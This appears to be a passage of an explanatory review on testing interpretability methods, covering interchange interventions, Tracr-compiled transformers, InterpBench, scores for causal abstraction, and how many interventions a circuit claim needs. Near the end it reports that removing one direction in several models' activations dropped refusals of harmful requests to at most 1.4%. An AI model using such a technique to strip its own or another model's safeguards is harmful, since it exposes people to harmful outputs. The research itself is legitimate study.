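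The cities task also shows how the methods perform on harder inputs. Each prompt began with two example cities from the same country, and the model's accuracy ranged from 89% when that country was Vietnam to 72% when it was Suriname. The best score for confidence fell from 0.933 with Vietnam to 0.739 with Suriname, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.932 and 0.931.

Another comparison suggests that the location of the variables matters, as well as the method. When tested on Chinese names, a probe trained on the located variable scored 0.806, while the same kind of probe trained on activations outside it scored 0.541. Both probes learned from the same familiar examples, so the located variable apparently contained information about correctness that carried over better to the new names.

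Success at this task is only indirect evidence that the model follows the proposed procedure. A swap may fail only because the new input puts the model in an unusual state, and unusual states may coincide with wrong answers whatever procedure the model uses. The reason for the failure matters little to a developer who wants to flag doubtful answers. A researcher who wants to identify the procedure would also have to show that rival procedures predict the model's mistakes less well.

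Huang and colleagues found that variables with higher interchange intervention accuracy were generally better at predicting right answers, but the relationship disappeared as the accuracy approached 100%. Some variables in early layers had high interchange accuracy but were still poor predictors. The researchers attribute this to the model computing these variables correctly whether or not its final answer is right. Similarly, Llama can compute a correct total for months, such as 30, and then give the wrong month.

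## Checking the test on systems whose mechanism is known

Sutter and colleagues trained their networks to follow a known procedure, so they could show that non-linear maps matched the wrong one. Researchers who study an ordinary network have no known procedure to check against, and may never discover that their method has given them a tidy but false explanation. It therefore makes sense to try a method first on a system that people already understand.

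### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested common neuroscience methods on a system whose mechanism is known, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the connections between its roughly 3,500 transistors accurately enough to simulate it running video games. Jonas and Kording treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviours of an animal.

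Neuroscientists often study what happens when part of a brain is damaged. The equivalent here was to jam one transistor at a time in the "on" position and check whether each game still got as far as drawing its first picture:

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

No transistor is specialised for a game. Each helps with some simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, and disabling it makes a game fail if the game's opening instructions depend on that operation. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might still conclude that some of the 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors", though the same transistors could easily matter to a fourth game.

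Neuroscientists also plot a neuron's response against a feature of what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors showed a strong relationship, but the researchers knew that the five they presented had no direct role in setting the brightness. They suspected that the pattern came from differences between stages of the game. A probe of a trained network can likewise find a correlation between some units and a feature that those units have no direct role in computing.

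Some analyses gave partly correct results. In one method, a region is taken to influence a second region if the first region's past activity helps to predict the second's. This method correctly detected that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but when the chip ran Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which closely followed the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. The chip does use these signals, but knowing about them does little to explain how it computes.

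Jonas and Kording could judge these results because they knew what a good explanation would look like. The processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and activates the units that carry it out. One unit does arithmetic. It contains an adder made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. This description is a functional analysis, and none of the methods produced anything like it, even with complete and noiseless data.

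The experiment was a difficult test of the methods in one respect, because a game uses many operations at once. The researchers thought they would have learned more from jamming transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single calculation. They also noted that they could have looked for an adder if they had known that processors contain them. A test by functional analogy starts with this kind of knowledge, so the results are not direct evidence against it, but they do show that a method can produce plausible findings about a system without explaining it.

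### Compiling a program into a transformer

A researcher can make a neural network with a known mechanism by writing the mechanism first. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) describe Tracr, a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Operations that act on each position separately become MLP layers, and operations that move information between positions become attention heads.

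One of their programs calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". It marks every "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, then averages the marks up to the current position. For the text "x a c x", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1, and the fractions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled transformer, a block calculates the marks and an attention head averages them. Each position has 14 activations, of which 12 describe the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction.

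Someone who tests an interpretability method on this network knows exactly which activation the method should find. But the network is unusually easy to interpret, because every variable has its own activations throughout the calculation, most of the weights are zero, and there is no superposition. A method that looks only at single activations would do well here but could fail badly on a network that spreads its variables over many neurons. Lindner and colleagues therefore regard success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for a method.

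They also tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing the list of activations. They kept the compiled weights fixed and trained a matrix that translates between the original list and a shorter one, penalizing any change in the layers' outputs. The "x" network worked essentially as well with six activations per position as with 14.

A network for sorting numbers matched its program less closely. The program finds each number's position in the sorted list by counting how many numbers are smaller, then moves the number there. After compression, the network still sorted almost perfectly, but the average similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones was only about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The compiled network had used a separate activation for each possible position, whereas the compressed one apparently used a single activation whose size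 gave the position. Gradient descent had changed how the position was stored, despite the penalty, so the program no longer described the network exactly.

### Training a network to have a given circuit

Interchange intervention training, which Geiger and other researchers introduced in 2022, is another way to produce a network whose mechanism is known. It reverses distributed alignment search. As in the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, the researcher decides in advance which parts of the network should hold the procedure's variables. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights until swapping those parts has the predicted effect.

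This does not prevent the rest of the network from influencing the answer. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a network that should compute 3*x* + 2 in one of its three internal nodes. Suppose the first node holds 3*x* + 2, the others hold *x* and −*x*, and the output is the sum of all three. The answer is always right because the last two nodes cancel. Swapping the first node also always gives the predicted answer, such as 14 for a base of 1 and a source of 4. But with the same inputs, swapping only the second node changes the answer from 5 to 8, although that node should have no role.

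Gupta and colleagues therefore added a third loss to the two that researchers already used:

- **Behaviour:** the error in the network's ordinary answers.
- **Interchange:** the difference between the network's answer and the procedure's after matching swaps.
- **Strictness:** the error in the network's answer after a swap in a part that has no role in the procedure.

The third loss would penalise the answer of 8. For most of the networks they added later, they swapped a random selection of unused parts at the same time. This makes the networks less likely to have backups, which would hide the effect of swapping one part alone.

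InterpBench contains 86 small transformers trained this way. The procedures for 85 of them came from RASP programs, and the other uses a simplified procedure for the indirect-object task. The researchers tested the method on 16 of the program-based networks and the indirect-object one. In most of these, swapping a part outside the intended circuit never changed the answer, and the largest effect of any such swap was to change the answer on 9% of inputs. In networks trained without the strictness loss, parts outside the circuit often affected the answer much more.

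Even so, these circuits are known less completely than an engineer knows the contents of a radio. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activations, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. For the network that calculates the fraction of "x" tokens, every answer changed by at least 0.05. Replacing many activations at once may put a network into an unnatural state, which would explain some of the damage. But the parts outside the circuit may also supply constant values that it needs, because the strictness loss penalises a part only if swapping its activations between inputs affects the answer. The training guarantees that the network passes interchange interventions, so a method that relies on them has an advantage on this benchmark.

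### Whether success on tidy networks carries over

InterpBench also partly tests the objection that compiled networks are too tidy. For the task of computing the fraction of "x" tokens, it compared the distribution of weights in one block with that of an ordinarily trained network. The distance was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the one trained to have the circuit, where 0 means identical. Interpretability methods also behaved more similarly on specially trained and ordinary networks than on compiled and ordinary ones.

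The objection is partly right. Automatic Circuit Discovery works backwards from the output and discards connections whose removal makes little difference. It generally identified the circuit at least as well in the compiled networks as in the trained ones, and often better. A researcher who tested it only on compiled networks would probably have overestimated how well it works on trained ones.

Gupta and colleagues then compared this method with four others. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside. Automatic Circuit Discovery clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep. An earlier comparison, on circuits people had identified by hand, had found little difference between the two. Automatic Circuit Discovery also beat edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every connection at once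 from gradients, but did only about as well as a version of it that averages the gradients over several intermediate points.

This ranking may not hold for ordinary networks. The gradients in the InterpBench networks were very small, possibly because the researchers had trained them until they passed every intervention. That could put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such small, single-purpose networks will not give accurate circuits for the best language models either. This argument is reasonable if the method fails because the task is difficult, but weaker if it fails because of something unusual in how the networks were trained.

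The alternative is to use circuits that researchers have found by hand, but these can be wrong. Gupta and colleagues swapped the activations of each component in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. Some heads outside the published circuit had larger effects than some heads inside it. Swapping the first position-by-position block, which the original study had not examined, changed the answer 99.9% of the time. A method that included this block would score worse against the published circuit, even though the block affects the answer.

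Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, raises a more general objection to testing methods on systems whose mechanism is known. Researchers who know the answer may credit a method with finding it when their own knowledge guided them. They also tend to build test systems with simple mechanisms, which favours methods that look for simple mechanisms, while trained networks may use algorithms that nobody has thought of. She recommends testing methods on ordinary trained networks instead. The researcher uses a method to form a hypothesis about the network, then runs new experiments to test the hypothesis's predictions.

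Gao and colleagues did something like this when they predicted from a circuit that very long lists would cause bracket errors. A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis was wrong, but a successful one might also have followed from a different hypothesis, and the researcher has no known mechanism to check it against. The two kinds of test work best together. Researchers can use known systems to eliminate bad methods, then use new predictions to check the explanations that the remaining methods produce.

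### Testing the measures of a match

Besides comparing methods for finding a mechanism, researchers need to check whether the scores they give proposed mechanisms can distinguish right explanations from wrong ones. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested over thirty such scores on simulated systems including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a transformer compiled with Tracr, and the MOS 6502. For each system, they wrote a high-level explanation that experts accept and deliberately wrong versions of it.

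Scores based on matching outputs, similar patterns of activity or how much information the parts carry did not reliably separate right from wrong explanations. Scores based on interventions did much better, though some worked better than others. In six more experiments, the researchers built wrong explanations that were hard to detect, either because they fitted ordinary observations as well as the right ones did or because they failed only under particular interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy, the usual score in this field, detected the wrong explanations in only two of the six experiments.

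The causal abstraction error was the score that exposed all six wrong explanations. To calculate it, a program sets one or more of the procedure's variables to chosen values, puts the matching parts of the system into a corresponding state, and measures how far the results differ. In some trials, the program also adds random noise to the parts that the explanation leaves out. If the explanation is right, the noise should make no difference, so any effect counts as an error. Without the noise, the score missed two of the six. Interchange intervention accuracy also lacks this check, and it compares only the final outputs.

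Méloux and colleagues designed both the score and the experiments, and chose experiments that represent the failures causal abstraction is meant to catch. The comparison therefore favoured scores of this family, but it is still informative that the family's usual score did so badly. In one experiment, the noise from the check on unused parts sometimes increased the error of the correct explanation, which made it harder to distinguish from the wrong one.

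For most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a wrong explanation almost every time. The number needed depends on how often the explanation is wrong. The researchers used Tracr to compile transformers that rank the numbers in a list, and tested an explanation that fails only when the first number is the smallest. This happens with probability 1/*ℓ* in a list of *ℓ* different numbers, and the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to *ℓ*. The size of the transformer had little separate effect.

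If an explanation fails on a fraction *p* of interventions, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 29 trials if *p* is 0.1 and 2,995 if *p* is 0.001. Thirty successful interventions are therefore good evidence that a network usually carries as the procedure does, but weak evidence that it does so for a rare kind of sum.

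The score also takes the alignment map as given, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map can still pass, as in the proof by Sutter and colleagues. The MOS 6502 shows how much easier it is to check an explanation than to find one. Jonas and Kording could not find the chip's organisation with the methods they tried, whereas Méloux and colleagues started from an accepted description of it and could test whether the transistors matched.

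### How many experiments a claim needs

Barez and colleagues report growing calls for interpretability researchers to make reproducible, falsifiable claims. One obstacle is that researchers rarely know how many interventions a claim requires. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out a minimum number.

They define a certificate as a rule for deciding when to assert a claim, such that the chance of ever asserting a false one is at most *α*, whatever the true mechanism is. The number of interventions it needs depends on how easily the experiment can distinguish the actual mechanism from mechanisms that would make the claim false. Let *θ* be the actual mechanism and *θ*′ one of the falsifying mechanisms. The experimenter can choose among several interventions, and *w*ₐ is the share of trials that she spends on intervention *a*. The information distance is

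*D*\*(*θ*) = max over *w* of [ min over *θ*′ of Σₐ *w*ₐ KL(*P*ₐ ‖ *P*′ₐ) ]

Here *P*ₐ and *P*′ₐ are the probabilities of the possible results of intervention *a* under the two mechanisms. KL is the average logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities when *θ* is true, so it measures how much one trial favours the truth on average. The minimum picks out the falsifying mechanism that is hardest to rule out, and the maximum assumes that the experimenter divides her trials in the best possible way. (Strictly, the minimum is a limit that no single mechanism need reach.)

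A certificate that is sure to assert a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

log(1/*α*) / *D*\*

interventions, where log is the natural logarithm. With *α* = 0.05 and *D*\* = 0.01, this is 3.00/0.01, or about 300. If *D*\* is zero, no number of trials is enough. This is the case when a researcher tries to certify from correct sums alone that a network carries, since a memorised table could give the same answers.

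For a claim about a circuit, *D*\* depends mainly on how close the circuit is to the required standard. Suppose the claim is that swapping a certain set of attention heads gives the predicted answer more than 90% of the time. If the true rate is 94%, then

*D*\* = 0.94 log(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 log(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.0102

and the minimum is about 293 interventions. If the true rate is 91%, *D*\* falls to about 0.0006 and the minimum rises to about 5,200. The gap is a quarter as large, and the cost is nearly 18 times as high. In general, the cost grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. The bound is also optimistic for ordinary values of *α*. In tests on small networks and GPT-2 models, the certificates that He and colleagues devised needed 3.5 to 19 times as many interventions as the bound.

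### Equal accuracy, different circuits

He and colleagues first tried the theory on networks small enough to check completely. They trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state with each item. Each network had six hidden units and learned to output whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 were right every time.

The researchers then looked for the smallest set of units that carries this information. They ran a network on two different three-digit beginnings, copied the values of some units from one run to the other, and let the network continue with three more digits. The swap succeeded if the answer fitted the beginning that the copied values came from. There are 512 combinations of two beginnings and an ending, so they could calculate the exact success rate for every set of units. Ten networks needed two units to exceed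 a 90% success rate, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

These numbers depend on the threshold, since a set of two units counts if it succeeds 91% of the time but not 89%. During training, some networks moved from one circuit size to another while their accuracy stayed at or near 100%. The networks clearly distribute the information differently, but the difference between a "two-unit" and a "three-unit" network may be small.

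Nobody can try every input to a language model, so He and colleagues used certificates. They audited seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on up to three tasks: the indirect-object task, naming a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, a search proposed small sets of attention heads, and a pilot study estimated how well swapping them worked. Before the main experiment, they recorded claims of the form "at most *k* heads are enough" and predicted how many interventions each would take.

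The researchers certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of the claims. These results show that the researchers could predict fairly well how many interventions a claim would need, and then test it with a known risk of error. The success rate does not mean that almost all claims about circuits are true, because the researchers selected claims that the pilot study supported and that they could test with a feasible number of interventions.

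Researchers often take the riskier approach of measuring a circuit's accuracy on a fixed set of prompts and accepting the claim if the average is high enough. When He and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 models with claims that were false by half a percentage point, it accepted 38% of them with 100 prompts and still accepted 16% with 2,000. One reason is that the highest-scoring of hundreds of candidate sets probably owes some of its score to luck. The certificates allow for the number of candidates and accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 audits.

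Showing that no smaller set is enough takes many more interventions, because it requires ruling out every smaller set. Testing all the heads in a model individually took about 1,000 interventions, and testing all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. The researchers certified the exact size of the smallest set in six of the 16 combinations of model and task. Three models from one family named capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed exactly two heads, while a smaller and a larger model each needed exactly three.

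### What a certified circuit leaves open

None of these certificates shows what the heads do. Networks that follow different procedures could store their results in the same number of heads, and the number could also vary among networks that follow the same procedure. The guarantee also covers only prompts like those the researchers sampled.

He and colleagues also certified that refusals of harmful requests depend on a single direction in five of the models. Removing the direction reduced the refusal rate from 65–91% to at most 1.4%, and adding such a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. The direction could represent either the harmfulness of a request or a decision to refuse that the model has already made for other reasons, since both would explain these results.

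The indirect-object task leaves a similar ambiguity. One prompt might read "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the prompt that supplies the swapped activations is the same except that "Mary gave" replaces "John gave". A successful swap changes the answer from "Mary" to "John". The swap would succeed whether the heads carry the position of the repeated name, the repeated name itself, or the finished answer, so this experiment has a *D*\* of zero for the question of which one they carry.

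A different swap would separate some of the possibilities. It would take the activations from "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where John is still the repeated name but now comes first. If the heads carry the repeated name's position, the original prompt should produce "John", because the model will treat the first name, Mary, as the repeated one. If they carry the repeated name itself or the finished answer, it should still produce "Mary".
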